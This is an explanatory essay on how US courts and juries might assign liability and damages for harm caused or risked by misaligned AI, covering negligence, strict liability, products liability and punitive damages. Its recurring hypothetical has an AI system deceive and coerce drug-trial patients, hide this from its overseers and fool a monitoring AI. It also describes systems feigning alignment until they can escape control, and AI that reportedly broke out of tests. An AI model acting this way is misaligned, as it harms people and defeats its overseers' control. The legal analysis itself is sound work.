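# How Courts and Juries Can Estimate the Harm Caused and Risked by Misaligned AI Systems

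## What judges and juries have to decide

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, usually for money. It covers most private lawsuits that do not rest on a broken contract, including those over car accidents, assaults, medical malpractice, defective products and, now, AI systems. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School lists early American cases against chatbot makers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Plaintiffs allege, among other things, that a chatbot encouraged an underage user to commit suicide, and that a chatbot endorsed a psychotic man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, after which he killed her.

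The judge or jury in such a case has to estimate how much the plaintiff lost and how much of that loss the company's conduct caused. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would have courts also estimate the catastrophic harm that the system might have caused but did not.

### The order of questions in a civil trial

Negligence is the ordinary ground for an American tort suit and, as Ramakrishnan reads current law, the only one that clearly applies to AI developers. The plaintiff, who is the person suing, must first show that the defendant had a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care not to cause this kind of injury. The plaintiff must then show a breach of that duty, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The third requirement is causation, which means at least that the injury would not have happened without the breach (lawyers call this a but-for cause).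 If the plaintiff proves all three, the court decides on compensatory damages, the money meant to cover the plaintiff's loss. In some cases it must also decide whether to add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish the defendant or deter others.

Judges resolve questions of law and juries resolve questions of fact. The Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 4* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress, traces this division in the federal courts to the Seventh Amendment. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and how much to award in damages. The Supreme Court has enforced this division, once correcting an appeals court for overriding a jury's finding about whether a stevedoring company had acted reasonably when a worker was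 hurt. If a case has no jury, the judge does both jobs. Whoever decides what happened and how much to award is usually called the "fact-finder".

A federal judge can end a case in the defendant's favor if the plaintiff's evidence is too weak, or set aside a jury verdict that goes against the evidence and order a new trial. The judge can also make the plaintiff choose between a smaller award and a new trial. Most disputes never reach a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service, jury trials resolved 5.5 percent of civil cases in 1962 and less than 1 percent in 2013. Juries still influence settlements, because what each side will accept depends on what it thinks a jury would do.

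The Ninth Circuit's *5.5 Punitive Damages*, a model instruction for federal trial judges in the western states, allows jurors to award punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct was malicious, oppressive or in reckless disregard of the plaintiff's rights. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025) is narrower for companies. It requires the plaintiff to prove malice, oppression or fraud, and to prove that an officer, director or managing agent of the company committed, authorized or later approved it. This test fits AI cases awkwardly because jurors must consider the state of mind of the company's managers, even if an AI system deceived people for weeks.

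Once a plaintiff clears the threshold for punitive damages, California gives jurors no fixed formula for the amount. They weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the harm, and what sum would punish and deter a defendant of that size. Some trials have two phases. Under an earlier edition of the state's instructions, the Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017), jurors in these trials first decide whether the conduct justifies punitive damages and hear about the amount later. The judge then checks whether the award exceeds the constitutional limit, which is a question of law.

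### Standards of proof and expert witnesses

A civil plaintiff must usually prove a claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required of a criminal prosecutor. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *1.6 Burden of Proof*, jurors must find the claim "more probably true than not true", so anything over an even chance is enough. Some questions require a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Neither instruction states its standard as a percentage.

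The plaintiff usually has to prove every element of negligence except duty on the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. The standard for punitive damages varies. California and several other western states require clear and convincing evidence, while federal courts have accepted the ordinary standard for some federal claims. Where the higher standard applies, a jury could find the evidence against an AI company strong enough for compensation but too weak for punitive damages.

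A standard of proof is different from the probability of an accident. The standard sets how sure the jury must be of a fact, and that fact can itself be a probability. Suppose a plaintiff claims that a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. A juror could find it more likely than not that the figure is about right and still think the disaster itself very unlikely. Judging such a claim is harder than deciding whether a driver ran a red light.

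Judges and juries rely on expert witnesses for technical matters. Ordinary witnesses mostly testify to what they saw or heard, but experts may also give opinions, within limits that the judge enforces before and during the trial. Under the standard instruction in the federal court for the District of Rhode Island, which is typical, jurors should not disregard an expert's opinion lightly but do not have to accept it. California courts add that an expert's opinion "is worth no more than the reasons upon which it rests", a line that the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony* repeats. An expert's opinion that an AI system was dangerous is therefore no use to the jury unless the expert explains how the evidence supports it.

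Each side normally hires its own experts. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked how a trial over a misaligned system would go. Weil expected "dueling experts", one calling the incident minor and the other calling it a sign of something much worse. Jurors who could not assess the system themselves would have to choose between them or settle on a figure in the middle. Weil thinks this is tolerable if juries' errors do not lean consistently one way, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. Whether real juries' errors are balanced in this way is an empirical question.

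### A drug trial run by a misaligned system

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the fullest version of Weil's standard illustration, a clinical trial. A company has an AI system run a trial of a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it deceives some patients into joining and coerces others instead of reporting the problem to the people in charge. It hides what it has done from its human overseers and fools a second AI system, less capable but more trusted, that was assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

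Weil made up this hypothetical case to show how misalignment can injure someone. A misaligned system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. Here the company wanted the trial completed, but did not intend the means the system used. In the interview with Filan, Weil says the system had learned to complete the study without learning the moral limits on how to do it.

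Misalignment is different from incompetence. If the recruiting system had misread a dosage table and poisoned someone, that would be a failure of capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries. But the system had to be quite capable to deceive patients, managers and a monitor together, and its failure was in what it used its abilities for.

### Harm done, harm caused and harm risked

The patients' lawsuit could call for estimates of three different amounts.

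One thing judges and juries have to decide is how much harm was done, including the injuries and the medical bills, lost earnings and suffering that came with them. Juries routinely put figures on such losses, though some figures are much less certain than others. Lost wages are documented, but for pain and suffering jurors hear testimony and come up with a number, a process Weil concedes is something of a black box. AI doesn't make this part harder, because a patient with a damaged liver has the same losses whether a person or a program did the recruiting.

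They also have to decide how much of that harm the defendant caused. Some patients might have volunteered even if the system had told them the truth, so the deception may have made no difference to them. Others may have had an illness that would have worsened anyway. There may also be several defendants. Filan asked Weil about a case in which one company builds a general model, a second adapts it to a particular task and a third deploys it. A plaintiff might be able to sue all three. In some states the plaintiff can then collect the whole award from any one of the companies, which has to recover the others' shares from them. In other states each company owes only its own share. Under either rule, somebody has to work out the shares.

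The last amount is the harm risked. In Weil's argument, a harm is compensable if it is small enough that the liable party or its insurer could pay for it, as the injuries in the drug trial would be. But if an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. In a worse disaster, there might be no working court to hear the case, or nobody left to bring it. Weil calls the chance of such harms uninsurable risk. The threshold for it is unsettled. Weil told Filan that existing policies seem to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover roughly a thousand deaths at the values US regulators place on a life, but the original proposal used a threshold of $1 trillion.

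A company that will never have to pay for the largest harms has too little financial reason to prevent them. Weil would therefore charge companies for uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in cases of compensable harm. These damages would apply in a "near miss" or "warning shot", where how the harm happened suggests that it could easily have been far worse. They would depend on the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible catastrophe's probability multiplied by its size. Weil also has a formula for dividing the damages among the plaintiffs.

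### Why capability and planning horizon matter

Judges and juries cannot use the injuries alone to determine how much harm the drug company risked, because two AI systems could injure the same patients in the same way and still pose very different dangers.

Part of the difference is planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system directs its own actions toward a goal. This is separate from the length of task it can complete, which is a measure of capability. A system might work competently for days on an assignment and have no goal beyond it. Suppose a recruiting system's only goal is to finish one trial. It has little reason to guard against what happens afterwards, because it will already have met its goal when the patients fall ill and the fraud comes to light. Its fault therefore shows early, when the damages are small enough for a company to pay.

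A system with a more ambitious, longer-term goal would have reason not to cheat on a drug trial, since discovery would probably lead the company to shut it down or retrain it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes how a system that better understood its own situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. In the meantime it would injure no patients, so nobody would learn of the danger from a lawsuit. A more capable system could pretend more convincingly and do more harm once it stopped pretending.

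This makes the drug trial ambiguous evidence. The system defeated the monitor that its owners relied on, which suggests that it could have hidden something worse. Yet it used that ability for a fraud that sick patients were likely to expose, which suggests narrow goals, a short horizon or a weak understanding of its position. Weil accepts both points, but the claim is about what the company knew when it chose to deploy the system. The company presumably believed, wrongly, that the system was aligned, so it probably had no good grounds for confidence that any failure would be small. If it could show that it had such grounds, for example from tests establishing that the system's goals were narrow, then on Weil's account it may not have risked anything terrible.

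The date of the estimate matters because, after the lawsuit, the company will have withdrawn the system and the danger from it will be close to zero. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil measures the risk as of the decision to train or deploy the system, using what the developer knew or should have known at that time. Weil also estimates separately whether the system could have carried out a given catastrophe and whether it would have done so if it could. A fact-finder needs both estimates, because a system poses little risk if it lacks either the means to do great damage or the tendency to do it.

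Filan objected that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with few small failures in between. Weil agreed that this was a real concern. Weil suggested that such a system might have no near misses, but a slightly different one probably would, and developers could not be sure in advance which kind they had built. This answer is plausible, but it is a guess about how AI systems fail, and Weil acknowledged that other policies would be necessary if it proved wrong.

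### The harm risked under current law

Under existing law, judges and juries decide how much harm was done and what share of it the defendant is responsible for. Making a developer pay for the harm it risked is a proposal for reform. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealized risks of this kind. Another obstacle is that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and a company that sincerely believed its system was safe may have been careless at most.

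Current law lets jurors consider harm that never happened, but only to a limited extent. In California, they may sometimes compare a punitive award with the potential harm to the plaintiff as well as the actual harm. The commentary to the Judicial Council of California's instruction uses a Supreme Court example in which a person fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a pair of glasses. The drug-trial patients could make a similar argument if the deception that made them ill might easily have killed them.

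They could not take it much further, because the potential harm in that comparison is harm to the plaintiff, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt are outside the lawsuit. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, jurors may consider a substantial risk to outsiders when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was, but they may not set the amount of punitive damages to punish the defendant for harm to anyone except the plaintiff. Weil's scheme would base that amount mainly on the risk to outsiders.

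State courts could change their own rules on punitive damages, though Weil thinks legislation is more likely. Either kind of change would have to satisfy the limits the Supreme Court has set under the Constitution's due process clause. Weil was still presenting the framework as a proposal in a talk at Harvard Law School in February 2026.

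## On what legal grounds an AI developer can be held liable

The drug-trial patients would have to choose a legal ground for their lawsuit, and what the jury must estimate depends on that choice. An AI developer might be liable on four grounds. In a negligence case, the jury weighs the risk the developer took against the burden of avoiding it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, which would apply if frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) counts as an abnormally dangerous activity. Products liability covers harm from defective products. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for harm an employee causes by driving a delivery van carelessly.

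### Negligence and the decision to release

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $2 million and eliminates a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm. The tool prevents $10 million in expected harm, so a developer that doesn't use it is negligent under this formula. Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

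Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks courts apply the negligence test too narrowly to catch the worst AI failures. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all when nobody knew how to make it safe.

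If the developer of the recruiting system ran every test known at the time and the system deceived patients anyway, the patients could not point to a precaution that the developer had skipped. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that in such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system can itself be the careless act. If a developer knows that a substantial risk remains after it has done everything it can, a jury may find that a reasonable company would have kept the system off the market. Courts have reasoned this way before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should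 not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Judges excuse a driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier, but Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms about driving, which do not cover the release of a system that may turn dangerous.

Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had answered a lawsuit over misaligned behavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI told the court that it had tested its model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that admitted it could not control the risk but released the system anyway would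 risk punitive damages.

The lawsuits so far are weak evidence of whether courts will treat releasing an AI system as negligent, because most of them concern chatbots and vulnerable users. OpenAI knew enough about the danger to those users to test for it, so these are not the cases Weil is worried about. *Lance* is also of limited use as a precedent, because it concerned a drug too harmful for anybody, while a general-purpose AI system may be useful to millions of people. Judges can also rule that a manufacturer had no duty when the plaintiff objects only to its having made the product. Ramakrishnan has shown that a court could treat a release as negligent, but whether courts will do so with a popular and useful system is still a guess, as is Weil's prediction that they won't.

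The answer greatly affects what jurors have to do. Under Weil's reading of negligence, they compare the cost of one precaution with the risk it would have removed. Under Ramakrishnan's, they may have to weigh all the remaining risk against all the good the system was likely to do. That comes close to estimating the harm risked, although jurors would only have to decide whether the risk was too great, not put a figure on it.

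### Treating the system's behavior as evidence of a breach

Even when a developer skipped an obvious precaution, the plaintiff has to find out about it, and the company holds the records. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs in egregious cases to find enough evidence eventually. But the search is expensive, so a plaintiff may accept a low settlement or never sue.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who showed that the system behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury on that fact alone, without expert testimony about what the developer should have done differently. Courts already allow something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, such as a surgical sponge left inside a patient. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat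 Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the circumstances without studying the car's data.

Judges could define a malfunction in several ways. The clearest definition is conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud or assault) if a human did it. A judge could also ask whether the system violated society's clear safety expectations or the developer's specific intentions. The milder version of the doctrine allows but does not require the jury to infer a breach, while under the stronger version the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Either version would help the drug-trial patients, because a human recruiter who lied to them about a dangerous trial would have committed fraud.

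No court has adopted the doctrine yet, and its logic depends on how rarely a careful developer's system misbehaves. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a test that would have caught the problem or knew about the problem and went ahead. This argument is persuasive when a system defrauds patients for weeks, but less so when it has one terrible conversation. A chatbot that holds a billion conversations a month and goes badly wrong in one of every ten million will still do so 100 times a month. The jury would need to know whether a careful developer could have achieved a lower rate, and a single transcript is poor evidence of that.

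Another worry is that plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction alone will stop seeking internal documents. Such investigations benefit everyone; in the car industry, for instance, private lawsuits have helped bring about recalls. Ramakrishnan answers that plaintiffs will keep looking, because juries award more when a company has behaved badly. The Raine family's complaint already alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan also thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a good case pay for an investigation that benefits the public.

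The doctrine does not help people to whom the developer owed no duty. Negligence law mostly does not compensate purely financial or emotional losses, so if a carelessly built AI sales agent swindled a customer, the customer might have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the developer's duty to cover such conduct, again by asking whether it would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The patients in the drug trial do not need this extension because they suffered physical injuries.

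### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger is strictly liable for the injuries that result, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil would apply the same rule to frontier AI. A jury would then decide only whether the system caused the injury and how much to award in damages, without having to find that the developer breached a duty of care.

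The judge normally decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. Many judges follow the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Under its test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that developing frontier AI is plainly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, so the key issue is how much risk remains despite reasonable care. Strict liability would therefore move the hardest estimate from the jury to the judge, who would make it for a whole type of activity instead of one company's conduct.

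Ramakrishnan doubts that frontier AI will qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts have usually applied strict liability for such activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which is why gun shops escape it. Dangerous AI capabilities are also likely to spread, and the more companies have them, the harder it becomes to call the activity uncommon. A narrower rule, limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, would require judges to draw awkward lines. Many capabilities fall between finding flaws in simple code, which seems harmless, and running a cyberattack on a power grid, which does not. Ramakrishnan sees no way to sort them except by asking how much risk they create and what might justify it, and a jury would already ask that in a negligence case.

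Strict liability could also discourage useful work. A medical chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient might then die. If the developer has to pay regardless of fault, it may train the system to say less, and other patients will lose good advice. Weil answers this kind of objection by arguing that governments should subsidize AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to suppress any answer that might get it sued.

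This objection is weak where a system deceives or coerces people, because nobody loses anything valuable when a developer prevents that. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability limited to egregious malfunctions would largely avoid the problem.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts will impose strict liability on AI developers. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to do so under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues the opposite, citing AI systems that had broken out of tests and into other organizations' computers. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, concedes that courts developed strict liability for injuries and property damage, while the early AI break-ins mainly exposed data.

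### When the developer could not pay

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for the worst malfunctions concerns harms that exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, and it can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, the cautious release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

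If the company is worth $800 billion, its expected loss under strict liability is 1% of that, or $8 billion, whichever release it chooses. Under negligence, caution could save it the full $8 billion if juries were certain to excuse the cautious release and condemn the other. If caution improved its chances of winning by only ten percentage points, it would still save $800 million, so on these numbers negligence gives the better incentive.

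But the incentive is weak compared with the danger. The expected harm is $10 billion for the cautious release and $50 billion for the dangerous one. The developer would bear at most a fifth of the $40 billion difference, or $8 billion, so it would still choose the dangerous release if that brought in an extra $9 billion. It would bear none of the difference if a jury would condemn both releases, which a jury might well do, because even the cautious one carries a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

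In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives a second example that can be checked more closely. A company worth $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Program cost plus expected liability under strict liability |
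|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for the public, but under strict liability the basic one is best for the company. Negligence improves on this if a jury would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, because the company would then pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it faces with the basic program. But if the jury correctly insisted on the comprehensive program, the company would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it would choose the basic program and risk being held liable. Negligence therefore leads the company to choose a better program here only if meeting the jury's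 standard costs it less than falling short.

Both examples also leave out Weil's punitive damages for near misses and the compulsory liability insurance that Weil says a federal law could include. With either, strict liability would no longer treat the two releases alike. One practical advantage of negligence, Ramakrishnan notes, is that it gives a company's lawyers an argument for caution. They can tell the chief executive that good testing might protect the company in court, which they could not say under strict liability.

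### Products liability

The patients might prefer to call the recruiting system a defective product. Many product claims concern a single faulty item, such as a cracked bottle, but a flaw in an AI model usually runs through every copy, so the patients would claim that its design was defective. Courts have two main tests for defective design.

In the risk-utility test, jurors ask whether a different design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that a 1998 Restatement moved design cases toward this test, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The patients would probably need an expert to describe a training method or a monitor that would have prevented the deception. If nobody knew of one, they would again face the problem Weil sees in negligence.

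In the consumer expectations test, jurors ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test is much easier for the patients to meet. No drug company expects software to lie to the people it recruits, and jurors can see that without estimating how often the system lied or how much it would have cost to prevent the lies. The test works less well for bystanders, because it is based mainly on the buyer's expectations and they never bought the product.

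Courts have not settled whether AI systems are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product and let the case continue. Ramakrishnan describes this as the first major tort suit over a modern chatbot. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Courts have also split over ordinary software. A Missouri appeals court has treated a ride-hailing app as a product, while a California state judge has ruled that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them go ahead. Axios reports that a European Union directive due to apply from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software.

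Even if every court followed *Garcia*, products liability would not cover some of the most worrying cases. It applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. An AI developer that sold the drug company its recruiting system would meet that condition. But if the developer ran the trial itself with a model it had never released, the patients would probably have no product claim. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap where someone steals a model because the developer stored it carelessly. These gaps matter because developers use their most powerful models inside the company, largely to speed up their own research. Negligence covers all these situations, since a company that creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes a duty of care whether or not it has sold anything.

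### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would treat AI systems like employees for this purpose. But the employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. The jury would instead have to decide whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

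Some proposals would make a company pay for its AI system's wrongdoing even if the company did nothing wrong itself, which Ramakrishnan regards as a kind of strict liability. A jury can fairly easily find wrongdoing if the system lied to patients. Deciding whether the system was careless is harder, because the jury needs a standard of care. A system might do a task better than most people but worse than most other AI systems, and jurors would have to decide which comparison counts.

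A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would write a version of this idea into law. Weil describes a user who tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, after which the system steals strangers' identities through fraudulent emails and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a victim proved that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Some torts require a state of mind such as intent. For those, jurors would presume that the system had whatever state of mind they would infer in a human who acted the same way, unless the developer rebutted the presumption. Jurors would not have to estimate a risk or judge the developer's precautions.

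### Incentives to avoid testing

Liability may reduce the amount of evidence that reaches a jury by discouraging developers from testing their models. A developer that tests its model for deception and finds some has created a document that plaintiffs' lawyers can use. As Ramakrishnan points out, the document may help prove that the model caused an injury. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Lawyers know this pattern from lawsuits over toxic chemicals. Regulators of chemicals, cars and consumer goods counter it by requiring tests and disclosures, but AI developers face much less pressure of that kind.

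Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer can use records of thorough testing in its defense, and that one that never looked for problems will seem careless to a jury, but thinks the records also give plaintiffs more to attack.

Another reply is that strict liability would solve the problem, since a company that has to pay anyway has less to fear from evidence of fault. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only a little, because juries would still award more against a company that knew of the danger. Strict liability might even make matters worse by giving developers a stronger reason to hide what their models have done. Suppose hackers use an AI model in an attack. The developer may have logs that prove it if the model runs on its servers, but if anyone can download the model, the victims might never find out which model the hackers used. In a negligence case, the developer might at least be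 held liable for choosing the riskier kind of release without good reason.

Weil argues, by contrast, that a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers, including ones that no regulator has thought of. This argument is most convincing for dangers that the company can fix. If it finds one that it doesn't know how to fix, as is often the case with misalignment, it must either withdraw a valuable system or keep selling it with proof of the danger in its files.

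Nobody has measured how much testing AI developers avoid for fear of lawsuits, and developers have published some damaging findings. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. California and New York have also passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Ramakrishnan still concludes that the government or independent experts need to check developers' testing before anyone is hurt. Without such checks, a jury that sees no bad test results cannot be sure whether the system passed its tests or the company avoided running them.

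### One rule or several

The four grounds suit different cases. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, products liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some kinds of harm. They also think lawyers have exaggerated the problem of AI's opacity, because jurors can often judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the system reached its decision. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also opposes applying strict liability to every AI harm, because a treadmill with AI in it is not as dangerous as a demolition robot.

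Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes dividing cases by type of injury. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries from AI regardless of fault, under a scheme modeled on workers' compensation, while claims over financial and legal AI would stay closer to existing law. One of Logue's conditions is that the remaining risk must be insurable. That is reasonable for car crashes, but a catastrophe that injured a whole population at once would seem to fail this condition.

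The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed strict liability for catastrophes, leaving smaller harms to existing law. Its model legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), would apply when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single event or over twelve months. Only companies that train or control models built with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable. A company that let others download its model would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model or by versions other people had made from it.

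The bill would relieve victims of proving a breach or a defect. Its lower threshold is sensible because a $1 billion harm is within the roughly $10 billion that Weil thinks insurance can cover. For harms far above $10 billion, the bill has the bankruptcy problem in Ramakrishnan's examples. A jury would still value only harm that had happened, because the bill does not make companies pay for harm they merely risked.

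California has made a smaller change. Since January 1, 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A defendant may still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. The developer of the recruiting system could not tell a California jury that the system had acted on its own, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the fraud. The model bill would go further and rule out the excuse that a model acted unexpectedly.

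In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to give judges principles that build on existing tort law. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads it, and Ramakrishnan is also taking part. The institute's advisers met to discuss a draft in June 2026. The principles will not bind any court, but judges facing a new kind of case often look to the institute's work.

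Members of Congress disagree about which ground to use. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), plaintiffs could sue developers for defective design, for failure to warn, for breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. Hawley's later bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is closer to negligence. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains, developers would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an AI agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported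 in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

A federal law could also weaken state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as first written, would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

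Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

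## Proving that the system and its maker's conduct caused the harm

If the drug-trial patients prove that the developer of the recruiting system was careless, they must still prove that this carelessness injured them. A jury must decide whether the system's action caused the injury, whether the developer's carelessness caused that action, and whether the injury was foreseeable enough to hold the developer liable.

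Proving that the system's action caused the injury can be hard, and not only for patients who might have joined the trial anyway. Ramakrishnan notes that in the Raine lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has alleged that the teenager already had a mental illness. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the hackers would have failed without the AI model they used. But most of the evidence concerns people and their medical or business records, and juries have long weighed such evidence in lawsuits over drugs and doctors.

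Some scholars call the link between the breach and the action tortious-aspect causation. Suppose a speeding driver hits a child. The driving caused the injury, but only the extra speed was careless, so the child's family must show that the driver would have missed the child at the legal limit. Similarly, the patients must show that the system would not have deceived them if its developer had taken reasonable care.

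Foreseeability is part of proximate cause, which limits liability for remote or freakish consequences. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that AI systems make foreseeability hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict how an agent will carry out a loosely worded task. Yao discusses Anat Lior's answer that courts can ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. Misalignment is foreseeable as a class of failure, even if nobody foresaw a particular fraud. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but thinks it gives courts little help in dividing blame among several parties.

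Another person's crime does not always break the chain of causation either. Under a Restatement rule that Ramakrishnan cites, a defendant can still be liable for the resulting harm if the likelihood of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A developer that carelessly let hackers use its model could not escape liability just because the hackers chose to attack.

### The skipped safety test

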